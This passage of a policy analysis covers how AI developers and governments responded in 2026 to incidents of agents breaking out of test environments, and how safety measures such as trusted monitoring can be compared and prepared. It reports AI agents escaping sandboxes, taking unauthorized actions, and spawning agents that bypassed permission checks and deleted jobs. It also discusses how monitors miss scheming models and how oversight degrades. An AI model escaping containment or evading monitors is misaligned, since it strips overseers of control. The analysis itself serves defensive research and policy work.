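| Anthropic and OpenAI admit embedded evaluators | October 15 and mid-November | One-off outside reviews | Access to secrets, less control over publicity | Unclear |

Among these responses, OpenAI's monitoring is the clearest case of a company adopting a costly safety measure after an incident. The company already had working monitors and had measured how they performed on other work, so extending them took only weeks. This supports the case for preparation, though OpenAI had prepared the monitors itself, for its own purposes. The overhead continues for as long as the monitoring does, whereas the computing power OpenAI used to investigate the break-in was a one-time expense, probably between $4 million and $15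 million, according to experts quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

Staff moves are weaker evidence that incidents bring change. Anthropic began reassigning engineers more than three months before it found its incidents. In April, its security team had judged that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defenses, partly because Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. Most of the reassigned teams had met their targets by early summer. Anthropic had therefore already made a costly response to a forecast about capability. Likewise, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that no incident had prompted Anthropic's training delay in November.

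At OpenAI the two causes are hard to separate, because the finding about Astra came less than three weeks after the company discovered the break-in. OpenAI first required monitoring of tool use during training and testing for every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the break-in. It extended the requirement to all of Astra's tool use only after deciding that Astra might be critical. So the incident probably led to the general rule, and the capability finding made it stricter for Astra. Either could have led to the training pause.

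Suspending internet access reduces risk but makes tests less informative, because a model tested offline may behave differently when it has access in real use. Anthropic had written in July that developers needed to weigh realism against risk. It already advised its outside testers to run hacking tests offline by default, so the October decision to extend this precaution to every internal evaluation needed little preparation.

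Embedded evaluators also grew out of a smaller measure, outside reviews of past incidents. By July 29, OpenAI had asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, to assess how its models had behaved during the break-in, and Anthropic was discussing a similar review with METR. Evaluators who work inside a company can notice problems earlier than such reviews can. Amodei called for embedded evaluators in September, while the incidents were in the news, so the incidents probably helped. But outside scrutiny had other supporters and other purposes, so the break-in shouldn't get all the credit.

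### The White House Accord and the stalled bills

The federal government's early response relied on plans it already had. In early August, the White House invited developers to discuss a newly finished framework for voluntary security testing. Officials told them the framework would not cover open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Republican attorneys general from several states asked OpenAI to preserve its documents about the break-in.

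Congress appeared close to acting in early September. Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (2026), published on September 10, reported that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill within a week. Six days later, and eight weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, Everett and Gold's *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (2026) reported that the chance of passing anything before the November elections was essentially gone. By September 29, talks between Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar had stalled, according to Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026).

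On the same day, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The document asks each company for four layers of control: monitoring of what its models can do, an internal team to verify the controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee responsible for the whole process. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to Scribner, Mills and Curi's *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (2026).

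The Accord requires very little of the companies. Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* criticizes it from the viewpoint of someone who used to negotiate binding security agreements with companies for the US government. The companies state that they "believe" each of them "should" adopt the controls, and nobody can enforce that wording. They use the word "will" only to promise regular meetings on standards. According to the article, the voluntary commitments that the Biden administration obtained in 2023 were more detailed.

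*Incumbent Advantage*, a blog post hostile to the large developers, argues that every signatory already had all four layers. It cites a line of the Accord about possibly turning these steps into law later as evidence of a commercial motive. If that happened, the six companies would have written rules they already met, while smaller competitors would have to build the same layers from scratch. The warning about who drafts the rules is fair, but the account of the companies' motives is weaker, because the same post notes that they had asked for binding federal oversight earlier that month.

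A stricter bill failed in the Senate on the day of the signing. Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, so one objection was enough to stop it. The bill would have created an AI Safety Board with power to set technical standards. It would have required developers to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release and to report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if national security was in imminent danger.

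Cruz objected that the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much power, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). He wanted a role for independent judges, and he wanted any federal standard to deal with the growing number of different state laws.

Congress already had proposals. Jay Obernolte, a House Republican, had introduced a bill on frontier AI in June, before the break-in, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The senators disagreed about who should hold the new powers and whether state laws should survive. The kind of preparation that helped the Treasury in 2008 might have shortened the argument, but only if it had included bargaining over those two questions as well as technical drafting.

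The window closed because of the election calendar, not because the public had lost interest. In an AP-NORC poll in September, 64 percent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. In one exit poll in November, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress. The election result may have reopened the window. Democrats won both chambers and promised to make AI a priority in January. Cruz also hoped for agreement on catastrophic risk in the new Congress, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. By early December, several bills were circulating, some with bipartisan support, but AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus on what a final law should contain. States may act sooner, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame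 and colleagues, 2026).

A political window may therefore close and reopen within months. A draft that misses the first opening can still be useful at the next one if someone keeps it up to date.

### The costly measures that nobody adopted

No developer stopped building more capable models. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both paused or slowed some of their work, but neither was stopping. People at the leading companies signed a letter in favor of pacing frontier AI development. At the end of August, Anthropic wrote that the world would benefit from a lawful and verifiable way for the whole industry to slow down together, as soon as possible. By December no such mechanism existed, and each company was still deciding alone how long to wait.

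The companies also did not fully adopt the most expensive kind of monitoring. In its riskier tests and training environments, Anthropic added detectors that block an action before it runs. For most other internal work by AI agents, it expanded monitoring that reviews the records afterwards. OpenAI described fully automatic shutdown as a goal, but in August it still relied on paging people.

The incidents did less to protect readable reasoning than might be expected. The models' written reasoning was among the best evidence OpenAI had about the break-in, and the company responded by putting more resources into reading it. OpenAI did not announce that it would give up any capability to keep the reasoning readable. Anthropic added technical protection against accidentally training on its models' reasoning, but did so in the spring, as part of the overhaul of its training environments.

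AI companies also remained unable to protect model weights against the most capable states. Anthropic's restrictions on its computing clusters were mostly part of its spring security drive, and OpenAI tightened access to its weights after July. The incidents put little pressure on either company to go much further, because none of the disclosed break-ins involved stolen weights.

The United States still had no federal requirement for outside review of a model before release. Warner's 45-day rule probably needed the least engineering of all the measures that failed in 2026. Developers could have complied using ordinary computers and existing staff, but they would have had to launch later.

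## How can candidate measures be compared?

AI safety researchers know of many more useful measures than companies are willing to adopt. Buck Shlegeris, who heads Redwood Research, thinks about 40 known measures, none of them especially hard, would deal with much of the risk from misaligned AI. But Shlegeris has become far more pessimistic about how many of them companies have the time or desire to adopt. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, an essay by the head of a think tank that tries to persuade policymakers, quotes Shlegeris on this.

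Anyone with a limited budget for preparation has to choose which measures to prepare. Early work on a measure is useful only if it changes what a company or government does after a trigger event. Some very effective measures need hardly any early work, so the measure that would reduce risk most may not be the best one to prepare.

### The gain from preparing

A short formula separates the things that matter:

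gain from preparing = p × e × (a1 − a0) − cost of preparing − side effects

Here p is the chance that a suitable trigger event happens while the measure can still help. Which events are suitable depends on the measure. The effect, e, is the share of the remaining risk (the risk that existing safeguards leave) that the measure removes if a company adopts it in time. The last two terms are the chances that a company adopts the measure in time after the event, with preparation (a1) and without it (a0).

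If somebody prepares the measure, it removes an expected p × e × a1 of the remaining risk. If nobody does, it removes an expected p × e × a0. The formula gives the difference, which is the benefit of preparing. It leaves out adoption without a trigger event, which is reasonable for measures that companies refuse in normal times.

Adoption in time requires somebody to accept the cost and the measure to work before the window closes. So each a is itself a product:

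a = chance that decision makers accept the cost × chance that the lead time then fits within the window

Preparation mostly raises the chance that a measure will be ready in time, by shortening the lead time. It can also raise the chance that executives will approve the measure, because they will more readily accept a cost that somebody has measured, and engineers may have found ways to reduce it.

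a0 is already high for a measure that a company would soon build itself. Other drawbacks count as side effects. One is the loss of early warnings, which lowers p for every other measure. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium* notes that not all safety work has this problem. For example, research on how to verify a treaty hardly changes how many warning signs appear.

### A worked example

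The numbers below are invented to show the arithmetic. They are not estimates of anything.

| Measure | p | e | a1 | a0 | Gain before costs and side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.024 |
| Security for model weights | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.034 |
| Halt to training | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.004 |

A gain of 0.034 means preparation removes an expected 3.4 percent of the remaining risk. If the remaining risk were a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, preparing the security measure would lower that chance by about a third of a percentage point.

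In this example, the halt removes the most risk when a company adopts it, twice as much as monitoring. But preparing it gains the least, because a company can stop training by giving an order. The obstacle is that executives do not want to give the order, and more engineering will not change that. Without preparation, the halt still provides four fifths of the benefit it would have with preparation, compared with a tenth for security.

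The result depends heavily on the definition of the measure. One company stopping one training run is very different from the United States and China slowing down together while each checks on the other. *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes such an agreement, which the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposed in July 2026. Each country would let the other's inspectors into its data centers, and the technology for monitoring them would take one or two years to prepare. Without that work, an agreement could hardly start in time. If a0 for the halt fell from 0.20 to 0.01, the gain would rise from 0.004 to 0.019, not far below the figure for monitoring. It therefore helps to split a broad measure like "slowing down" into its parts before scoring them.

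Nobody can know these inputs precisely, but a ranking may stay the same even if the estimates are far off. Security ranks above monitoring here as long as the chance of security's trigger event is above about 18 percent. The halt would match monitoring only if preparation raised the halt's chance of adoption from 20 to 50 percent. People who disagree about an exact probability may still agree on whether it is above or below such a break-even point.

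Cost can reverse the ranking. Suppose preparing the monitoring costs $5 million and preparing the security costs $50 million (also invented figures). Monitoring then removes about seven times as much risk per dollar, although security removes more in total. A small charity would choose monitoring, while a government that could afford both would probably want both.

The gains in the table also cannot be added. If monitoring removes 20 percent of the risk and security removes 30 percent of what is left, the two together remove 44 percent, not 50. Some measures instead increase each other's value, such as monitoring a model's reasoning and keeping that reasoning readable. The monitor loses much of its value if the reasoning becomes unreadable.

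### What happens to a measure while it waits

A trigger event may be years away, and measures differ in how well they last until then. Some are storable, meaning they can be built once and kept cheaply until they are needed. Monitoring software, a draft law and a written procedure for stopping a training run are all fairly storable. They still need occasional attention, because a monitor that worked on last year's models may miss what this year's models do. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of disaster scenarios that the US government wrote in the mid-2000s, which continued to shape a national list of emergency capabilities long after the threats had changed.

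A long-lead measure takes longer to build than any likely window lasts, so a0 is close to zero. Examples include protecting model weights against the most capable states and developing the technology to verify an international slowdown. Half-finished preparation may achieve little for such a measure. If a project takes 24 months and the window lasts six, preparation that cuts the remaining work to 12 months still leaves it too late. That preparation may still help, though, because nobody knows how long the window will be and a political window may reopen.

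Redwood Research's *Planning for extreme AI risks* recommends that a hypothetical AI developer spend most of its safety resources on long-lead preparation until AI has made the developer's software research more than about three times as fast. The three main uses for those resources are achieving extreme security, raising awareness of the risks, and getting ready to have AI systems do safety research.

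Other measures are perishable, meaning that they exist today but disappear unless somebody maintains them. Readable reasoning may be perishable, if a company that has trained it away cannot easily get it back. A team that has practiced shutting down a training run also loses its skill as people leave. Preparing a perishable measure means keeping it from lapsing, so a0 is the chance of adoption after it has lapsed.

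A perishable measure also costs money to maintain until the trigger event comes. If the event has a 20 percent chance of happening each year, the average wait is five years, so upkeep of $1 million a year comes to about $5 million. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) describes how systems meant to give early warning of danger shrink without steady funding to periodic check-ins that warn nobody in time. People then see less reason to fund them, and they shrink further.

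Many measures combine these properties. For example, the text of an emergency procedure is storable, the staff's skill in using it is perishable, and the secure hardware it relies on may take years to build. Delaying a storable measure by a year loses a year of readiness, but a perishable measure that goes a year without upkeep could be lost permanently.

### How much cost would people accept?

The chance that decision makers accept a cost depends on how seriously they take the risk. Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist at Redwood Research, divides this political will into levels. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, matches each level to the time it would buy for safety work. According to a machine-written abstract of the post, which also includes a Plan E, the levels are:

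| Plan | Who is willing to act | What safety work gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | About 10 years |
| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years |
| C | The leading AI company | The 2 to 9 months by which it leads its competitors |
| D | A small team inside the company | A limited amount of compute |
| E | Almost nobody | Close to nothing, so the priority is to build political will |

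The abstract reports that Greenblatt estimates the chance of AI takeover at 7 percent under Plan A and 75 percent under Plan E. *The current bottleneck* adds an estimate of about 45 percent for Plan D, which it describes as roughly today's world, with perhaps ten people in each company trying to implement safety measures. It also reports that Greenblatt later raised the Plan A estimate to about 19 percent. Moving from Plan D to Plan A cuts the risk by 84 percent using the earlier Plan A estimate and by 58 percent using the later one. These are one researcher's judgments, and such a large revision is a good reason not to rely on the exact values.

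The AI Futures Project reworked the plans in its July 2026 scenario, *AI 2040*. According to *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Plan A became a slowdown agreed with China, and Plan B became an attempt to gain time by sabotaging other countries' projects. Plan C became "Burn the Lead", and Plan D became a race to superintelligence. The group added a Plan S, which would shut down AI development entirely, but does not recommend it because the agreement it requires would be hard to reach and unstable.

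Plan C has the clearest time limit. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* assumes that the leading company is 1 to 12 months ahead and willing to slow down for several months, though still inclined to keep going. The roadmap recommends spending most of those months on a single pause, when AI systems can take over AI research and safety research from people. Stronger models would speed up safety work more, so each month of delay at that point would produce more of it. But the company would have to control its models until then, and the roadmap accepts some risk that it would fail. It describes a takeover by misaligned AI as arguably the most likely outcome even if a company follows the plan.

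Under a plan like this, every measure that slows a company down uses up some of the same few months of lead. Suppose monitoring slows research by 5 percent, another invented figure. Over a year, it would reduce the company's lead by about 18 days, so executives could compare it directly with an 18-day pause.

OpenAI's two-week pause was short on this scale. Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks was 15 to 70 percent of a lead of two to nine months, but it covered only one stage of training. These delays put both companies somewhere between Plans D and C. At that level, monitoring that uses a fifth of a model's compute was acceptable for at least some work. A verified international slowdown needs political will close to that of Plan A, so its a1 cannot exceed the chance of getting that much political will, however good the technology is.

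Greenblatt concludes in the abstract of his post that most effort should go into improving Plans C and D, because the levels of political will they assume are the most likely. *The current bottleneck* objects that this treats political will as fixed when advocates could increase it, and argues for moving people from research to advocacy. Its author acknowledges having an interest, since the author's think tank does this kind of advocacy.

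Each side seems partly right, because the terms in the formula multiply. Suppose a campaign makes more events count as serious warnings and doubles the chance of a trigger event for security from 0.25 to 0.5. The campaign removes an extra 0.038 of the remaining risk if somebody has prepared the security measure, about ten times the 0.004 it removes if nobody has. Advocacy for a long-lead measure therefore reduces risk little unless engineers are also working on the measure, and their work is more useful if the advocates succeed. The objection is strongest for a measure that a company can adopt with a single order, because political will is then nearly the whole problem.

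### Comparing measures without probabilities

Sometimes even a rough probability is little better than a guess. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND study by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), points out that defense planners face the same difficulty and don't wait for agreement about how likely a war is before they plan for it. They choose scenarios that are plausible, serious and hard to handle, and prepare for those. The study adds that a 20 percent forecast of some event gives officials little information about whether a particular action would change the outcome. In the formula, that forecast supplies p but not a1 − a0.

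In August 2026, Mengesha and colleagues published a procedure for governments based on this approach. They borrowed it from capability-based planning, which is used in defense and disaster management. Planners start from what an organization must be able to do in many different crises, rather than from which crisis is most likely.

The procedure begins with a library of scenarios in four classes: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, AI-enabled biological threats, and AI-enabled cyberattacks. For each class, the researchers chose three features with two possible values each and looked for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations, to avoid collecting only the crises they already had in mind. For loss of control, the features are whether the AI is concentrated or widespread, whether the harm is tangible, and whether AI has begun to improve itself. In an older American set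 compiled without such a rule, 12 of the 15 scenarios concerned terrorism.

Next comes a list of 65 government capabilities, each of which combines an action with a target, such as containing deployed models. Raters judge every capability in every scenario. They begin with three yes-or-no questions, which the researchers call gates:

- Applicable: does the scenario create a need for this capability?
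- Deployable: could a competent government use it in time without preparing specifically for it?
- Necessary: would the response fail without it, because nothing could replace it?

They then score the capability from one to three for effectiveness and from one to three for the harm its use would cause. The scales are deliberately coarse because a few raters can produce a reliable ranking more easily than precise scores.

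The Deployable gate is a rough test for a readiness gap. Raters apply it at the last moment before further delay would make the capability less effective or more harmful, roughly when the window closes. A capability that fails the gate has an a0 near zero.

A government can then apply one of five decision rules to the ratings. Each rule counts the share of scenarios in which a capability meets certain conditions:

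| Decision rule | When a capability counts |
|---|---|
| No-regret | It helps at least partly and does no severe harm |
| Decisive-only | It changes the course of the crisis and does no severe harm |
| Do-no-harm | It helps at least partly and costs only money and effort |
| Load-bearing | It helps at least partly and has no substitute |
| Worst-case | It meets the load-bearing test in a scenario that threatens human survival |

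All of these rules can be applied to the same set of ratings without estimating probabilities. Someone who worries mostly about extinction can use the worst-case rule, and someone who fears that governments will abuse emergency powers can use do-no-harm.

The researchers tried the procedure on 13 of the 65 capabilities. Twelve of them generally needed preparation before the crisis. The need was greatest for loss of control and concentration of power, while existing institutions could improvise more of the response to biological and cyber threats. Two capabilities, getting government institutions working on the crisis and acting jointly with other countries, ranked near the top under almost every rule. If this result held up in a larger trial, a government could start preparing those two before settling its attitude to risk.

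The decisive-only rule produced a very different result. Containing deployed models changed the course of the crisis in 32 percent of scenarios, the highest share of any capability, while getting institutions working did so in only 4 percent. Capabilities that help a little in many crises can therefore rank above one that matters a great deal in a few.

In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities were irreplaceable, so a government with 11 of them might still fail. This is a problem for the formula because it scores measures one at a time. For example, stopping a run that has gone wrong requires both a monitor to detect the problem and someone with the authority to stop the run. When measures depend on one another this closely, it makes more sense to score them as a single measure.

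Mengesha and colleagues rightly put little weight on their rankings. At most two people rated each capability, and the raters belonged to the research team. The agreement between the five rules is also weaker evidence than it looks, because all of them require a capability to be at least partly effective and so were likely to favor similar ones. Leaving out probabilities does not make the method neutral either, because every scenario counts equally and the weights therefore depend on which scenarios are chosen.

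In a full rating, several experts would rate each of 65 capabilities in each of 28 scenarios, or 1,820 pairs. Even then, the method would not determine how a government should divide its budget or when to spend it.

### Applying the method to companies

Mengesha and colleagues wrote their procedure for governments, and several parts have to change for a company. The most important is the raters' assumption that a government is acting in good faith and will use a capability once it sees the need. A company may see the need and still refuse, for fear of falling behind competitors. So the ratings need another gate, where raters judge whether the company would accept the sacrifice. They could do this using Greenblatt's plans, by recording the lowest level of political will at which a company would adopt each measure.

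Governments and companies also differ in when they want a measure. Mengesha and colleagues separate capabilities that a responsible government wants before anything fails, such as detection and monitoring, from those it wants only afterwards, such as containment. A company often wants costly monitoring only after a failure, as OpenAI did for its hacking tests in 2026.

A yes or no on the Deployable gate would also hide large differences between companies. One developer may need two weeks to extend a monitor it already runs, while another has to build one from scratch. Raters could record each company's lead time in months and compare it with short and long windows.

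The harm score also has to cover more, because a government's emergency powers mainly threaten the people they affect, whereas a company's safeguards can inconvenience its customers or let a less careful competitor take the lead. The company's own losses belong under the new cost gate, so that raters do not count them twice.

Trusted monitoring is an example of how such ratings would work. If an agent breaks out of a test environment, monitoring applies, and a company with tested monitors can extend them within weeks. If a foreign state copies the weights, the company cannot monitor the stolen copy, so monitoring fails the first gate as a response to that copy. It may still help protect the next model if an AI agent inside the company helped the thieves. A procedure for quickly cutting off access to the weights would be useful in both scenarios and do better under the no-regret rule, even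 if it removed less risk in either one.

Companies have reasons to avoid this kind of exercise. Mengesha argues that they invest too little in standby capacity because they would bear the cost while everyone shares the benefit. Published triggers would also limit executives' freedom and weaken their position in talks with regulators. Mengesha proposes a public registry where AI companies, cloud providers and government agencies file their plans for a common set of scenarios, including what would make them act, what they would do and which resources they have set aside. Companies could also post bonds that they would forfeit if they failed to act when their own trigger was met.

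A registry might make companies more willing to accept costs, because each could see what its competitors had promised. In climate cooperation experiments that Mengesha cites, people who wanted to prevent a disaster together largely stopped paying to prevent it when they did not know what threshold would trigger it. Mengesha attributes this to doubt about what the others would do. Filed plans would also give outsiders better evidence about a0, since a plan with no staff, budget or deadline is unlikely to work in time.

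## What would it take to have trusted AI models monitor all of a company's AI agents?

By the end of 2026, companies had taken monitoring further than any other candidate measure. OpenAI and Anthropic ran automated checks on most of what their AI agents did internally. But OpenAI's main monitor was its strongest model, not a weaker one it had more reason to trust, and both companies had incidents in places their monitors did not cover.

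### What the monitor does

An agent repeatedly writes some reasoning, takes an action such as running a command, and reads the result. A trusted monitor reads the record of these steps, along with a description of the task, and scores how suspicious they look. It flags anything that scores above a threshold chosen by the company.

If the strongest model were scheming, a second copy of it might let harmful actions through. A weaker model would find it harder to keep up such a plan, and the company has usually tested it for longer. But a weaker model is also a less accurate monitor. METR had agents pursue a second task alongside an ordinary one while another model tried to notice the extra task. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that the monitor's accuracy depended on how strong it was compared with the agent.

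OpenAI put accuracy first when choosing a monitor for its internal coding agents. In March 2026 it mainly used GPT-5.4 Thinking, then its most powerful model, according to *How we monitor internal coding agents*, a post by an employee. One reader objected that a scheming model was unlikely to report itself. The employee shared the concern but still preferred the strongest model for now, partly because most of the misbehavior seen so far came from models fixated on finishing a task. OpenAI also had older models check the same records. This arrangement makes sense for overeager agents, but it is a weaker defense against scheming, which is the main reason to want a trusted monitor.

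The company also has to decide what to do with a flagged action. Logging it for later review takes few resources and interrupts nobody, but the action still goes ahead. Delaying it gives a slower, better check time to finish. Blocking it prevents harm but disrupts legitimate work whenever the monitor is wrong. A person can also review the record and decide what to do.

Real systems combine these responses. Anthropic's detector for risky tests blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that pauses a long-running agent and alerts the employee using it, who can let the agent continue. This is quick, but it leaves the decision to someone who wants the task finished.

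Any monitor will miss some harmful actions and flag some harmless ones, and it will probably miss more as agents become more capable.

### Compute and reviewers

As a hypothetical example, if a monitor uses a tenth as much compute per token as the agent and reads each of the agent's tokens once, it adds about 10 percent to the agent's compute.

Monitoring takes more compute if the monitor has to reread earlier steps to understand the latest one. Suppose a task has 100 steps of 1,000 tokens each. Reading the record once takes 100,000 tokens. Rereading the whole record so far after every tenth step takes 550,000, and doing so after every step takes about 5 million. Engineers can reduce this by storing the monitor's earlier work or by checking less often. For its most sensitive work, OpenAI checks at the end of each turn and whenever an agent condenses its earlier work to free up space, according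 to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. The company is moving toward checks at least every 30 minutes.

Screening also saves money. Suppose a simple detector adds 1 percent to the agent's compute costs and passes 5 percent of the activity to an investigator that costs twice as much per token as the agent. Monitoring then adds 1 + (5 × 2) = 11 percent to those costs, and the suspicious cases get a far better check than a cheap monitor could give them.

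If the simple detector misses something, nobody may look at it again. OpenAI therefore sends the next stage a random 5 percent of the activity that its detectors clear. A sample like this also helps estimate roughly how many problems the detectors miss. If reviewers found three real problems in it, the estimate would be about 60 in total.

OpenAI's actual overhead is about 20 percent, twice the figure in the simplest example, perhaps because the later stages of its monitoring use powerful models. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes this as a fifth of a computing cluster, which is too high, because 20 units of monitoring for every 100 units of monitored work is a sixth of the total. The figure also covers only inference (running a model) and not training, which needs a lot of additional computing.

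The number of reviewers depends mostly on how often the monitor raises an alarm. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day and the monitor flags 0.1 percent of them. At five minutes each, reviewing the flags takes:

1,000 flags × 5 minutes = 5,000 minutes, or about 83 hours

That is a day's work for 14 people who each review for six hours. If the monitor flags 1 percent, the company needs about 140 people. Covering weekends with staff who work five days a week raises these figures to about 20 and 195.

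Most of the flags would be false alarms. If ten of the million actions are harmful and the monitor catches nine, about one flag in 110 would be real at the lower rate and about one in 1,100 at the higher. Someone who has dismissed a hundred false alarms in a row could easily dismiss a real one. Anthropic's reviewers wrongly dismissed some flags on training environments, where faults were far more common than harmful actions are in this example.

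OpenAI's early experience suggests that monitoring can produce few alerts. By March 2026 its system had checked tens of millions of internal coding sessions over five months. About 1,000 of them triggered moderate alerts and none triggered the most serious kind, SecurityBrief New Zealand reports. That is about seven alerts a day, and many came from the company's own tests. Even if each took an hour to review, one or two people could handle them. But a company can reduce the number of alerts by raising the threshold, so a low count doesn't prove that little went wrong.

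When alerts are rare but urgent, the main expense is having someone available. A week has 168 hours, and a reviewer who does six hours a day for five days covers 30 of them, so keeping one reviewer on duty at all times takes about 5.6 people. OpenAI pages three teams for its most serious alerts, so it would need about 17 people to keep someone from each team awake and ready.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic monitor now

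OpenAI has published the most detail about its coverage, which grew quickly after July.

| Date in 2026 | Company | What it reported monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| March | OpenAI | 99.9% of internal coding traffic |
| August | OpenAI | All training and tests that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol; all of Astra's tool use |
| August | Anthropic | Most internal use of agents, checked afterwards; riskier tests and training, checked in real time |
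| October | OpenAI | All training runs and tests of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra; all internal use of Codex, its coding agent |
| November | OpenAI | All internal deployments that use tools; most other internal and external deployment |

A high percentage can mislead. The March figure was a share of coding traffic and did not include the hacking tests in which the July break-in began.

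OpenAI later replayed the July incident with its October monitors running, and the monitors raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. Diario TI's *OpenAI* notes that the company did this reconstruction itself and that no outside check has been published.

A real escape on September 20 is better evidence, because nobody planned it. A model in training got limited internet access through a network flaw. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days. But this is a single case, and it doesn't show whether the monitors missed other escapes.

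Eight days after that escape, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to operate, and is used in nuclear power and aviation. OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI treats a full safety case as a distant goal.

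The guidelines recommend a live monitor tuned to miss as little as possible, with alerts that reach someone on call and automatically pause the run. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they cover only reinforcement learning, not a model's later use inside or outside the company. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) extends the company's policy to those later stages and requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next.

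OpenAI gives monitoring a smaller role for models in public use. The system card for GPT-6 Astra (the safety document published with the model) describes monitoring as an extra layer of protection and a way to see misbehavior. According to *Astra is hard to monitor*, the card also says that nothing can replace a well-aligned model.

Anthropic's monitoring has had more gaps. Its February risk report listed automatic review of coding sessions after the fact, checks on proposed code changes, and security monitoring. In April, Anthropic said it hoped to improve its internal monitoring coverage. By August, the after-the-fact checks still missed some employees and some work on sensitive computing clusters, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report from that month.

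The companies reported all these figures themselves, though embedded evaluators may now be able to check some of them. In March, the OpenAI employee thought that other developers had worse monitoring, with weaker staffing, coverage and ability. The employee works for a competitor and so is not a neutral judge, but few other companies have published enough to show whether this is true.

### The readiness gap

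OpenAI's dates give a rough idea of the lead time. Its coding monitor had been running since about October 2025, and the company reported covering all internal tool use about 13 months later, in November 2026. For the last four of those months, after the break-in, monitoring had the full support of the company's leaders. A company starting from nothing after an incident could work faster than OpenAI did in its first year, but it would struggle to finish within a window of a few weeks or months.

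A company needs complete logs early, since a monitor can check only what the company records. At Anthropic, old instructions led an agent to start other agents outside the monitoring system, with permission checks switched off. One of them deleted a large number of computing jobs, and staff learned of these agents only from the damage. Anthropic thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record that could confirm this. The company has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the permission checks. OpenAI's guidelines recommend storing transcripts so that nobody can alter them afterwards.

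Finding every place where agents run is slow. In March, OpenAI's remaining 0.1 percent came mostly from custom or local setups, which engineers must connect one at a time. A safeguard can be missing from one system for months. Anthropic ran 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months without its bioweapon filters, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Those filters look for misuse by people, but monitoring for misbehavior by agents can have the same kind of gap.

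Reviewers need to know the company's systems well enough to tell an odd but harmless command from a dangerous one. Few outsiders could do that in their first week. A company could train people beforehand by having them review old alerts mixed with staged incidents, which would also show how many real cases they miss.

OpenAI's most visible improvement was in the authority to stop work. In August its staff still had to answer a page and pause the activity themselves. By November it had a system called Control Room that can stop research models from producing further output within 35 seconds of an order, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI built it into the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a research team never made an off switch, but someone still has to be willing to give the order.

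How much delay employees will tolerate limits how strict the system can be. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 steps to finish a task and every flagged step waits 30 minutes for a person to review it. At a flag rate of 0.1 percent, these waits add half an hour to the average task. At 1 percent they add five hours, and employees will look for ways around the monitor. Holding only the most dangerous actions for review, such as deleting data or opening a network connection, would keep most tasks moving.

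The last requirement is a trusted model that stays available and good enough. This may be hard to meet because developers retire old models, and those still available can be expensive. In the discussion of OpenAI's March post, one reader pointed out that GPT-4 costs more per token than the newer GPT-5 models. Small versions of new models are cheap, but developers often train them on the outputs of the large ones, so they might inherit the same misalignment. A monitor that deserves trust could therefore cost more than the invented price of a tenth. Unlike the software, which is storable, this part of the measure is perishable, because a company would have to choose the model in advance, keep it running and retest it against each new agent.

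### How oversight may weaken

Changes in the agents could also make monitors less effective. In *Loss of Oversight*, a study for Britain's AI Security Institute, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 experts from AI developers, government, nonprofits and universities, reviewed the research, and identified more than 20 ways oversight could degrade. They concluded that oversight will probably degrade unless developers act, and that newer methods are not mature enough to make up for the loss.

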